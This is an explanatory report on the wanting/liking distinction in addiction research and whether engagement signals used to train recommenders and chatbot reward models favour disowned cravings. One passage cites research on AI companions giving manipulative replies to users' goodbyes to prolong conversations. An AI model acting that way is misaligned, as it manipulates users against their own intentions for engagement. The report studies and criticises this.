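# Wanting Without Liking, and Engagement Signals as Training Data for AI

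## The question and the terms it needs

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish two parts of what makes something rewarding: wanting, the pull towards a reward, and liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together in ordinary life, but Berridge and Robinson argued in 1993 that drug addiction separates them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) restates the theory that in vulnerable people, the pull of the drug grows out of proportion to the pleasure, whether the pleasure declines or stays the same.

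The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn from records of what people pursue, such as which posts they click on, how long they watch, and whether they keep a conversation going. If people can pursue things they neither enjoy much nor wish to want, a system that learns from what they pursue may come to supply those things.

### One evening's scrolling

Suppose a student opens a social media feed at 11:00 p.m., meaning to look for ten minutes. The first clips make her laugh. By 11:30 they barely amuse her, and she notices this but keeps scrolling. At 12:30 she puts the phone down and wishes she had stopped at 11:10.

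The student is fictional, but people do report evenings like hers. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people for a week, mostly undergraduates who used social media for more than an hour or two a day, and collected survey answers on 1,445 sessions. The amount by which people overran their intended time predicted regret more strongly than the length of the session did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36, and the coefficient for length fell to 0.18 when both were in the same model. Regret was also higher at night and after people had used productivity apps.

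Participants estimated the gap themselves, so someone who already regrets an evening may also remember having planned a shorter one. A person can also regret an evening they enjoyed throughout, because regret is a judgement that another choice would have been better. The study therefore supports the end of the student's story, where she wishes she had stopped, but provides much less evidence for the middle, where the clips stop being fun.

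Some teenagers give similar accounts of using chatbots. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analyses 318 posts by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds about Character.AI, an app for talking with artificial characters. The teenagers wrote about lost sleep, slipping schoolwork and returning to the app after trying to leave. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "craving" and "quit", so the posts show that some teenagers have this experience, but not how many.

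### Wanting, liking and endorsement

The student keeps scrolling at midnight because of wanting, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action, whether or not she enjoys the reward or judges it worth having. The technical name is incentive salience. A cue is a sight, sound, place or thought that has come to predict a reward, such as the opening frame of the next clip. Robinson and Berridge describe wanting as coming in bursts when a cue appears, which fits a feed rather well because a feed presents one cue after another.

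This sense of "wanting" is narrower than the everyday one. The student also wants, in the everyday sense, to be awake for a lecture at nine. That is a considered desire, meaning a conscious aim based on what she expects or believes about its object. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* also distinguishes considered desire, which has a goal the person could state, from wanting, which depends less on stated goals and more on cues. Berridge and Robinson mark the technical sense by putting "wanting" in quotation marks. This report instead uses the plain word for the technical sense and "considered desire" for the everyday one.

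Liking is the pleasure she feels while a clip plays, also called its hedonic impact. It was high at eleven and low by midnight. Drawing on dopamine experiments that began in rats, Berridge and Robinson argue that different brain circuits produce wanting and liking. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) describes the circuitry of wanting as large and robust and that of liking as smaller and more fragile.

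Endorsement is her reflective approval of being moved by a given desire, whereas liking is directed at the clip itself. Suppose a friend asks her at breakfast whether she is content to be someone who gets drawn into watching clips for an hour and a half, and she says no. Then her desire to keep watching was a disowned craving, meaning a strong want that moves a person who, on reflection, would rather not be moved by it. Philosophers' standard example is the unwilling addict.

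Endorsing a want is separate from liking what it leads to. She might have enjoyed scrolling until half past twelve and still wished at breakfast that she hadn't wanted to. She might also endorse her desire to practise scales, even if practising gives her little pleasure. This distinction matters later because writers on engagement often treat regret and boredom as one complaint, though regret about scrolling is evidence about endorsement and boredom is evidence about liking.

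### How a click becomes training data

An engagement signal is a record of what a user did that developers use to train or tune a system. Examples are a click, time spent, a further message or a return visit. Dwell time, the time a user stays on an item, is one of the most common. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) calls optimising for clicks, dwell time or likes the "de facto practice" in recommender systems, the software that decides what a feed shows next.

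A recommender uses records of behaviour to rank posts. Each time the platform shows someone a post, it logs the user, their history, the post and what they did, for example that they did not reply and stayed eleven seconds. A model learns from a very large number of these records to predict what a given user will do with a post they have not yet seen. The platform then scores the candidate posts by these predictions and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top.

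X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, sets this out in the notes to its published code. For every candidate post a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, clicking, dwelling, muting and blocking. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In a made-up example of the formula, a like has weight 1, dwelling has weight 0.5 and blocking the author has weight −5. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 30% chance that the student dwells on it, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A quarrel between strangers has a 4% chance of a like, a 70% chance of dwelling and a 1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.04 + 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.34 and ranks above the photo. X's score does include some objections from the user, since blocks, mutes and reports push a post down, but the student at midnight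 keeps watching and does none of these things.

With chatbots, the usual intermediary is a reward model, which learns to predict a score for an AI system's output. Developers then use the score to select outputs or to reinforce them in further training. The scores that the reward model learns from often come from people whom the developer pays to compare replies, but they can also come from what users do after a reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and characters, took scores from its users' behavior.

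The procedure starts by labeling each chatbot reply in a set of stored conversations. A reply gets a 1 if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and a 0 otherwise. If that number is one, any answer from the user counts as success. The reward model learns to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. When a user later writes something, the chatbot drafts several replies (four, in most of the experiments), the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This method doesn't require asking users anything, though Chai also tried labels that come closer to asking, including star ratings and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

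Irvine and colleagues trust the signal because users whom a chatbot captivates will probably talk to it for longer and come back more often. They then infer from long conversations that the replies were good, which works to the extent that little else makes conversations long. They also describe the target as replies that are "engaging and enjoyable" and use one label for both properties, which are distinct on Berridge and Robinson's account.

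The practice relies on an assumption economists call revealed preference, that people's choices show what they prefer. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms depend on this assumption whenever they infer what users want from click rates and dwell time. They add that it would mislead even a platform that aimed only to make its users happy, much as it misleads a host who keeps refilling an emptied bowl of potato chips. Under this assumption, the student preferred ninety minutes of clips to sleep. The log records the ninety minutes but not how the clips felt at midnight or what she said at breakfast.

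Not every developer claims to work this way. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are also a form of revealed preference, measured over a longer period. However, the post doesn't claim that they feed into training, and a company can monitor a signal without training on it.

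### The argument

With these terms the worry about engagement signals can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Wanting can grow while liking does not.
2. Wanting of that kind is often disowned.
3. Clicks, dwell time and continued conversation track wanting more closely than they track liking or endorsement.
4. A system that maximises these signals moves towards outputs for which wanting exceeds liking and endorsement.

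Therefore engagement signals systematically favour disowned cravings.

The premises come from different literatures, and someone could accept any one of them without the others. The claim that wanting can outgrow liking comes from addiction research. Robinson and Berridge originally made it about drug use in susceptible people, and they now think that some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters undergo a similar change without any drug. The claim about disowning starts from the same review, which describes urges that persist "often despite a sincere desire to quit". How much of this applies to a student with a phone is still an open question.

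The claim about what the signals track has some support in computer science. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to and miss what they would choose on reflection. This is close to the premise but not quite the same, because a fast reaction can be pleasant and the person may be happy to have it.

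*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives an example of the effect of maximising engagement. Someone at work opens a music service to hear calm music. They are also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them and keep them listening longer. The platform earns more from longer listening, so it has a reason to play the singer, although the listener would get more out of the calm music. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines the same concern in chatbots, using an experiment to test whether manipulative replies to a user's goodbye prolong the conversation after the user meant to leave, and whether enjoyment has anything to do with it.

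"Exceeds" suggests that wanting, liking and endorsement share a common scale, but they don't. A workable version of the claim is that the system drifts towards outputs that rank higher, compared with other outputs, for wanting than for liking or endorsement. A want that exceeds endorsement is also not necessarily a disowned craving, because the student may have no view about some of the things that hold her attention. The step from weak endorsement to disowning depends on the argument's second premise, and on the assumption that this premise is true of the wants that recommenders and chatbots actually find.

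A system can also arrive at such outputs in two ways. It can find pulls that a person already has, as the music service does with the singer, or it can strengthen a pull by repeatedly feeding it. Only strengthening requires wanting to grow over time in the way Robinson and Berridge describe, so part of the argument could still hold even if ordinary users experience nothing like addiction.

### What "systematically" could mean

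The conclusion depends a good deal on how one word is read. Suppose the student's phone has both the clips, which she is drawn to but wishes she weren't, and a long exchange of messages with her sister, which she is eager for and glad to be eager for.

The strongest reading is that the signals reward disowned cravings over endorsed wants in every case, so the clips would outscore the sister every evening. One endorsed activity that reliably earns more clicks and minutes than a disowned one is enough to refute this.

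On a more moderate reading, the signal is biased only when a person's strongest want conflicts with what she endorses. On evenings when the messages pull harder than the clips, she endorses her strongest want, and a system that maximises engagement serves her well. When the clips pull harder and she would rather be answering her sister, the signal favours the clips. The amount of harm then depends on how often people feel this conflict in front of a screen, which researchers can count.

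Alternatively, the signals may not distinguish what the student craves from what she endorses. Ninety minutes of clips and ninety minutes of messages produce the same dwell time in the log, so the system treats them as equally good. In this case the system has no bias towards cravings as such, and "favour" is too strong a word. What the student gets depends on what is available and how strongly each option attracts her, and the system will sometimes promote what she endorses by luck.

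Kleinberg and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep these readings apart. In their mathematical model, some changes to a platform's content that raise engagement leave users worse off, and others leave them better off. The readings also call for different fixes. If the signals always reward craving, developers should stop training on them. If the signals mislead only when wanting and liking conflict, developers need a way to detect that conflict. If the signals just don't distinguish wanting from liking, a second source of information may be enough, such as asking the student at breakfast.

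## What incentive salience is, and how it differs from pleasure

In the 1980s most neuroscientists who studied reward believed that dopamine produces pleasure. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and food, sex and drugs all activate the dopamine cells that run from the midbrain to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that includes the nucleus accumbens. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, trace the pleasure view mainly to the neuroscientist Roy Wise. His "anhedonia hypothesis" held that blocking an animal's dopamine removes the pleasure it would normally get from things it enjoys. Wise later withdrew that claim, but by then journalists were calling dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical.

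The view rested on good evidence about behaviour. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs work less for food, and clumsiness alone doesn't explain it. When a toxin destroys their dopamine neurons, rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and starve unless someone feeds them. But these tests measure what an animal does to get a reward. To conclude anything about pleasure, the experimenter has to assume that an animal pursues a reward in proportion to how much it enjoys it. This is the same revealed-preference assumption as in the example of the student with a phone.

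Recordings from dopamine neurons gave an early hint that the assumption was wrong. In untrained monkeys, the neurons fired when a tasty liquid reached the mouth. Once a light had preceded the food many times, they fired at the light and often stayed quiet when the food arrived, which is odd if their firing is the pleasure of eating. Berridge and Robinson don't consider this strong evidence. Some of the monkeys had gone through 10,000 to 30,000 trials, enough to turn a response into a habit, and firing at the light would also make sense if the neurons signalled a prediction. To settle the question, researchers had to change the amount of dopamine and measure pleasure separately from pursuit.

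### A measure of liking that needs no pursuit

Berridge used facial reactions to measure pleasure. Babies lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter on their first day of life, before they can fake an expression. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, and so do rats, which stick out their tongues rhythmically for sugar, and gape and shake their heads at bitter quinine. In the taste-reactivity test, the experimenter counts these reactions while running a solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat doesn't have to approach, press or choose anything.

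The reactions change with the pleasantness of a taste even when its chemistry stays the same, which is evidence that they reflect enjoyment and are not just a reflex that registers sugar. Hunger affects them, and so does learning to avoid a taste. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) also describes rats with a salt deficiency, which react as favourably to a solution three times as salty as seawater as they do to sugar. In these rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum, the main target of the accumbens, fire as vigorously for the salt as for the sugar.

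The test can't show that the rat feels anything. Berridge and Robinson put "liking" in quotation marks because they mean a core reaction that normally produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes it as an objective process that underlies subjective pleasure. If liking means felt pleasure, as it did for the student and her clips, then lip-licking is only evidence of liking, and one could accept the rat results while doubting how far they apply to feelings. The test also measures reactions to tastes, and has no obvious counterpart for a video clip.

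### Taking dopamine away

Berridge at first believed that dopamine caused pleasure, so he expected dopamine-blocking drugs to suppress rats' favourable reactions to sweetness. The drugs left those reactions unchanged. He and his colleagues then injected 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. Robinson and Berridge recount that rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the accumbens and dorsal striatum never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but still reacted normally to sugar solution in the mouth.

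Two further experiments in the 1998 paper make it harder to dismiss these faces as leftover reflexes. In one, taste-aversion training taught the depleted rats to dislike the sweet solution they had previously liked, and they began to gape at it. In the other, diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats without acting through dopamine, increased their favourable reactions. The rats could therefore learn a new dislike, and enjoy a taste more than usual, with almost no dopamine.

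The remaining one or two per cent of the dopamine might have been enough for pleasure. Even so, pleasure and pursuit would depend on dopamine very differently, because the same amount would sustain normal reactions to sweetness but be too little to get a starving rat to take a mouthful of food. A better objection is that the experiment shows only that rats don't need dopamine for liking. Extra dopamine might still add pleasure.

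### Adding dopamine

In experiments on rodents, raising dopamine has increased wanting without increasing liking. In one described by Berridge and colleagues, rats learned to work for sugar and learned that a cue meant sugar was coming. When the researchers then tested them with no sugar available, the rats worked harder during the thirty seconds that the cue was on. Injecting amphetamine into the accumbens, which raises dopamine there, greatly increased this extra effort, but only while the cue was present. The same injection did not increase the rats' favourable reactions to the taste of sugar. Mice with a mutation that leaves more dopamine between their neurons also show more wanting for sweet rewards but no more liking.

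Other chemicals do increase liking. Berridge's group found that an opioid drug doubles or triples a rat's favourable reactions to sugar if they inject it into a particular cubic millimetre of the accumbens, less than a tenth of that structure. Almost anywhere else in the accumbens, the same drug makes the rat eat more without making the taste more pleasant. This is the evidence for the earlier remark that the circuitry of liking is smaller and more fragile than that of wanting. The drug also increases eating when injected into this "hedonic hotspot", so stimulating the hotspot doesn't increase liking without also increasing wanting. The clearest case of liking without wanting is still the rat that has lost its dopamine.

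People can rate their own pleasure, so researchers don't have to read their faces. Robinson and Berridge cite studies of patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine. The patients gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and to chocolate or vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about such things. Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who has his own theory of motivation and disagrees with Berridge on many points, accepts similar findings. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he reports that drugs and diets that suppress dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted food, cocaine or heroin, but didn't change their ratings of the pleasure.

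The human results are weaker than the rat results in one respect, because people who say how much they want a milkshake may be expressing wanting, a considered desire, or a mixture. Their ratings of pleasure are easier to interpret and are direct evidence against the older view. Robinson and Berridge complain that prominent addiction researchers still slip into that view, and quote Nora Volkow and colleagues writing in 2016 that reduced dopamine signalling dulls the brain's sensitivity to pleasure.

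### Wanting without a considered desire

Berridge and colleagues distinguish wanting, in their sense, from ordinary desire as well as from pleasure. Considered desire depends largely on the cortex, whereas wanting depends more on structures below the cortex and doesn't require elaborate expectations. Their example is crack cocaine users who scrabble on the floor for white granules that they know are not cocaine. The users still want the granules, though they believe them worthless and so have no reason to pick them up.

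Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment described by the cocaine researcher Marian Fischman, in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. One day, one button gave saline and the other gave a dose of cocaine so low that the users felt no pleasure or arousal and their cardiovascular readings did not change. They told the researchers that both buttons delivered placebo, and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they also described as placebo, but not for actual placebo.

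Robinson and Berridge read this as wanting with neither conscious desire for the target nor conscious pleasure. They seem right about desire, since it is hard to consciously prefer one button while believing that both do the same thing. The claim about pleasure is less clear. In 2009 Berridge and colleagues cited the same research as a possible example of an unconscious liking reaction, in which part of the brain responds favourably to the drug but the person feels nothing. The two readings are compatible, because both say that no pleasure was felt. But if an unconscious liking reaction is possible, the study can't show that wanting operated without any hedonic reaction, which is what the experiments with rats on amphetamine are supposed to show. The drug could also have strengthened a simple habit of pressing, without giving the button any motivational pull.

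The study does show that people can be unreliable when they report what they pursue. A log of the users' button presses would have been a more accurate record of their preference than their own reports were.

This can also happen without a drug. In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers flashed happy or angry faces at ordinary adults too briefly for them to see. The faces changed how much people wanted a drink offered afterwards, but the people noticed no change in how they felt. The shift was modest and far from craving, but it suggests that people can fail to notice influences on their wanting even when nobody has interfered with their brains.

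### Wanting and learned prediction

A cue for a reward lets an animal predict that the reward is coming. Perhaps the cue attracts the animal only because of this prediction, in which case wanting would be the same as expecting something good. The computational neuroscientists McClure, Daw and Montague proposed a model of roughly this kind, in which a cue's incentive salience is its learned value. This value goes up or down when a reward turns out better or worse than predicted.

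Untreated rats provide some evidence against this. Suppose a lever slides out of the wall shortly before food drops into a tray, and the food arrives whatever the rat does. All the rats learn that the lever predicts food, but it attracts only some of them, called sign-trackers. They run to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it as if trying to eat it, and they will learn a new task just to make it appear. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait there. Berridge and colleagues conclude that an animal can learn what a cue predicts without the cue itself becoming attractive.

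Goal-trackers also show wanting. They nibble and bite the food tray with equal enthusiasm, so they differ from sign-trackers in what attracts them. This difference separates the information in a cue from its pull, but it doesn't show whether a rat's total wanting follows the total reward it expects. To test that, researchers need to change a cue's pull without changing what the animal has learned about it.

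### An equation for the pull of a cue

The idea that this is possible is older than the dopamine experiments. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivating power of the reward it predicts. Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the state of the body, so the smell of bread attracts a hungry person more than a full one.

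Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into mathematics. In their model the pull of a cue at the moment an animal meets it is

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, in which the cue is present, and Ṽ(sₜ) is the cue's pull. The term rₜ is the learned value of the immediate reward associated with the cue, positive for something nice and negative for something nasty. The factor κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain relevant to that reward, and r̃(rₜ, κ) is the reward's value after κ has modified it. V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts this value because it comes later.

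The modification takes one of two forms:

r̃ = κ × rₜ  or  r̃ = rₜ + log κ

The value of κ is always positive. It rises above 1 when an appetite grows or a drug stimulates the dopamine system, and falls below 1 when the animal is full. When κ is 1, both forms of the equation reduce to the ordinary learned value that McClure and colleagues meant. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt affects cues for salt but not cues for sugar.

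For example, suppose a rat has learned to associate a lever with a horribly salty taste, so that rₜ = −1.3, and nothing of value follows, so the second term is zero. While the rat has enough salt, κ is 1 and the lever's pull is −1.3, so the rat avoids it. If the rat becomes severely short of salt and κ rises to 5, the additive form gives −1.3 + ln 5 ≈ 0.3. The lever is now mildly attractive, even though rₜ, which holds everything the rat has learned, is still −1.3.

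The multiplicative form could not produce this change, because it would give 5 × −1.3 = −6.5, making the lever more repellent than before. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication for the more common cases, in which a cue becomes more or less attractive without changing from attractive to repellent or the reverse, and addition for reversals. They rejected letting κ go negative because multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the order of preferences. The most disgusting of three salt solutions would become the most delicious, whereas in real reversals the best of a group usually remains the best.

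The equation also predicts that when one cue leads to a second, and the second to a reward, a rise in κ should mostly strengthen the pull of the second cue, because no reward directly follows the first for κ to multiply. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned such a sequence, with sugar as the reward. Neurons in the rats' ventral pallidum normally fired most at the first cue, the one that predicts everything after it. After amphetamine, or after repeated earlier doses had left the dopamine system more sensitive, the firing shifted towards the second cue. The response to the sugar itself did not change.

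This result is hard to explain if amphetamine only makes rats expect more. It is weaker evidence for the equation, which is quite flexible. Nobody measures κ separately and then checks the size of the resulting pull, and whether the equation adds or multiplies depends on the outcome to be explained. Zhang and colleagues concede that multiplication might be enough to explain the neural firing in their salt experiment. The equation is best read as a precise statement of the theory's claim that a change of state can alter a cue's pull immediately, without new learning.

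### Rats drawn to a cue for disgusting salt

The salty lever comes from a real experiment in Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, with rats that had never been short of salt. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson of the addiction theory.) Whenever one metal lever slid out with a sound, a solution as salty as the Dead Sea went into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

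The researchers then gave the rats two drugs overnight that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. When the salt lever first came out, the rats went to it at once, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, once their sodium had returned to normal, their attraction to the salt lever largely disappeared.

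A model in which wanting equals learned value can't explain the rats' behavior. Everything they had learned about the lever was bad, and in such a model its value could not rise until they tasted the salt again. Some theorists add a planning system, which represents what leads to what and can adjust more quickly. But in the versions Zhang and colleagues discuss, this system still has to learn a goal's new value from experience.

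These rats no longer disliked the salty solution when they came to want it, although the paper's running title, "'Wanting' What You Know Is Bad", suggests that they wanted something they disliked. When the researchers ran the solution into their mouths later that day, favourable reactions were forty times more frequent than on any earlier day. Over 80 per cent of the rats had already made some favourable faces at the lever alone. The experiment therefore separates wanting from past learning, but not from liking, because wanting and liking reversed together.

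Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats drop below their resting activity when a normal rat tastes salt, but when the rat is deficient in sodium, they respond more strongly to salt than they did to sugar. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, no other food switches between punishment and reward in this way. Wild animals can run short of sodium, and rats may have evolved an innate appetite for it that they have for little else.

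### Does wanting normally work through liking?

Rolls doesn't dispute the experiments with dopamine drugs, but he questions what we can conclude from them about a normally working brain. He thinks wanting normally works by changing how rewarding a thing is. For example, hunger makes food taste better, and the better taste makes the animal go after it.

Much of Rolls's evidence comes from feeding monkeys and people until they are full. Monkeys reach for a food while they are hungry and stop when they are full, and neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that represents the value of rewards, stop responding to that food at the same point. People who eat their fill of one food rate its pleasantness at around zero, sometimes slightly below. If the experimenter then unexpectedly offers a different food, they find it pleasant and eat more. In all these cases, pursuit and pleasure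 rise and fall together. When they do not, Rolls says, the cause is often artificial interference with dopamine, or a disorder such as addiction to amphetamine or cocaine. He also considers the rat a much worse model of the human brain than the macaque.

Rolls describes the evidence quite accurately. The cases in which wanting and liking clearly separated involved a toxin, an injection of amphetamine, a mutation, a disease or an intravenous drug. In the salt experiment, the researchers imitated a natural appetite, and wanting and liking changed together, as Rolls would expect. Sign-trackers are an exception to the pattern of interference, since they received only food and still bit an inedible lever. They may have liked biting it, though, so it is unclear whether they count against him.

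The feeding studies don't establish Rolls's account of the mechanism either. Hunger might increase the pull of food by making it more pleasant, as he thinks, or it might increase the pull and the pleasantness through separate circuits. Berridge and Robinson also hold that hunger raises both, so the two accounts predict the same ratings. Telling them apart requires intervening on one circuit and observing the other, and Rolls calls those interventions artificial. The dopamine experiments seem to favour Berridge on the mechanism. They provide very little evidence about how often wanting and liking separate in healthy people who have taken no drugs, and Rolls's expectation that this is uncommon remains reasonable.

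His account also suggests an ordinary explanation for why the student was still scrolling at midnight. The feed showed her a different clip each time, just as the experimenter brings out a different dish, so she may have enjoyed each one a little even after ninety minutes. If so, her ratings of the clips as she watched them should fall about as fast as her readiness to watch another. If instead cues in the feed drive wanting independently of liking, her ratings should drop while she keeps scrolling as eagerly as before.

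## Whether wanting grows without liking in addiction

Rolls thinks that pursuit and pleasure normally rise and fall together, but makes an exception for addiction. The argument about engagement signals also takes its first premise from addiction. In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed that wanting grows in addiction because of incentive sensitisation, a lasting increase in how strongly the brain's dopamine systems respond to a reward and its cues.

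They wanted to explain facts that older theories didn't. The usual account at the time was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. But people take up nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. People also finish detoxification, go home, and relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

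### From repeated doses to stronger wanting

In the 1980s a growing number of studies found that some effects of a drug get stronger with repeated use, which is called sensitisation and is the opposite of tolerance. Rats repeatedly given amphetamine or cocaine run about more in response to it, and their brains release more dopamine. Robinson and Berridge recall that early theorists, themselves included, didn't at first think sensitisation was related to addiction. If dopamine produced pleasure, a sensitised user would enjoy the drug more and could take less of it, which doesn't describe people with addictions.

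The experiments on rats' facial reactions removed this obstacle. If dopamine produces wanting, a sensitised user should want the drug more without enjoying it more. The theory combines three claims:

1. Repeated use of an addictive drug, with gaps between doses, sensitises the dopamine systems of vulnerable people.
2. The change lasts for months or years after they stop.
3. These systems produce wanting, especially when a cue triggers them, and do not produce liking.

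So a vulnerable person who keeps using the drug will want it more and more, whatever happens to the pleasure. The extra wanting is for the drug in particular because the drug and its cues repeatedly occur together with surges of dopamine.

The second claim is how the theory explains relapse. Withdrawal is powerful but fades within days or weeks, whereas sensitisation lasts. Tolerance can hide sensitisation for a while. Rats that have taken cocaine for more than six hours a day may look less responsive to the drug just after they stop, but they show sensitisation when tested thirty days later. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this helps explain why craving for cocaine is often stronger after a month without it than in the first few days.

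Some evidence from patients is consistent with a lasting change in wanting. *Changes in neurobiological markers of reactivity to alcohol-related stimuli in alcohol-dependent patients* followed 154 people with alcohol use disorder through two years of outpatient treatment. Their startle reflex while they looked at pictures of alcohol didn't change significantly over that time, and neither did their levels of the stress hormone cortisol before and after looking at them. But these measures only indirectly reflect how much a cue makes someone want alcohol, and they may have stayed the same because they aren't sensitive to recovery.

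### Why craving comes and goes

A sensitised dopamine system overreacts to particular cues, such as the sight of a pipe, a street where the person used to buy, or a vivid memory of taking the drug. It isn't overactive all the time, so wanting comes in bursts, which stress or excitement can make stronger. Someone may feel no wish to use in the morning, then encounter a cue in the afternoon and want the drug.

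Places can also suppress the response. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which flight attendants who smoked typically didn't crave cigarettes in the middle of a long flight. The craving appeared towards the end, when they would soon be able to smoke. If falling nicotine levels alone caused the craving, it should climb steadily from take-off.

Robinson and Berridge use the same idea to explain brain scans that seem to show the opposite of sensitisation. Several studies have found that people with cocaine addiction release less dopamine than other people when they receive a stimulant, or have fewer dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge acknowledged in 2008 that the results conflicted. They now reply that heavy drug use may reduce the number of receptors, and that people don't expect to get cocaine in a hospital scanner. Scans did show a sensitised response when researchers let cocaine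 users prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but a study without the equipment did not find one.

The reply is plausible, and the flight attendants show that such expectations affect craving. But it also lets the theory explain any scan result. It would be more convincing if researchers predicted the difference in advance, then scanned the same people with and without their equipment. For now, the first claim is much better established in rats than in people with addictions, although Robinson and Berridge quote a 2022 review by the neuroscientist Marco Leyton that finds "compelling evidence" of dopamine sensitisation in primates, including humans.

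### Most people who try a drug do not become addicted

Robinson and Berridge do not claim that drugs sensitise everyone. By their figures, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, while fewer than 4 per cent of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and Robinson and Berridge suspect that many of them never developed much sensitisation. Such people may use drugs to fit in, for pleasure, or to feel less anxious, and the theory isn't needed to explain their drug use.

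In animals, susceptibility to sensitisation depends on genes, sex, hormones, earlier stress, where the drug is taken and the pattern of use. Rats that can take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them become more sensitised, and work harder for the drug, than rats with continuous access for six hours or more.

The appeal to vulnerability can become circular, because a defender of the theory can always say that someone who used heroin for years without becoming addicted wasn't vulnerable. To avoid this, researchers need to measure sensitisation first and then see who becomes addicted. Some studies come close to this. For example, heroin users whose attention is more strongly drawn to pictures of heroin are more likely to relapse within three months. But such studies start with people who are already addicted, so they can predict relapse but not who becomes addicted in the first place.

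### Ten years of drinkers

To test the theory directly in people, researchers would have to measure wanting and liking separately before any participants are addicted, and again as some become addicted. Andrea King's group at the University of Chicago has done this with alcohol and reports the results in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder* (King, Vena and colleagues, 2021).

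The researchers recruited 190 drinkers aged 21 to 35, none of whom had ever been dependent on alcohol. They were either light drinkers, who had one to five drinks a week, or heavy drinkers, who had ten to forty and binged every week. Each attended two sessions in a laboratory furnished like a living room, one with a large dose of alcohol (0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight) and one with a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which was which, and participants were told only that the cup might contain a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol, a placebo or a mixture. Participants rated how they felt at intervals over the next three hours. The researchers repeated the procedure five and ten years later, and 163 participants returned for the final round.

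After ten years, 39 people, or 21 per cent of those followed up, had alcohol use disorder, the current diagnosis for problem drinking. From the start, this group had liked the effects of alcohol more than the others did. Over the decade, their wanting rose compared with that of the others (p = 0.001). Their liking stayed high and seemed to rise somewhat, but the increase was not statistically significant. King and colleagues concluded that theirs was the first longitudinal study to support the central claim of incentive-sensitisation theory.

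The result supports the theory less clearly than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper tests each rating separately, and finding a significant rise in wanting but not in liking doesn't show that wanting rose more. Among people who developed the disorder, the estimated extra growth was 2.20 for wanting and 1.09 for liking, with standard errors of 0.70 and 0.60. Wanting probably grew faster, but with only 39 people, these estimates can't rule out similar growth in both. The paper also reports the p-value for the rise in liking as 0.104 in the text but 0.068 in a table, and the latter is fairly close to the conventional threshold of 0.05.

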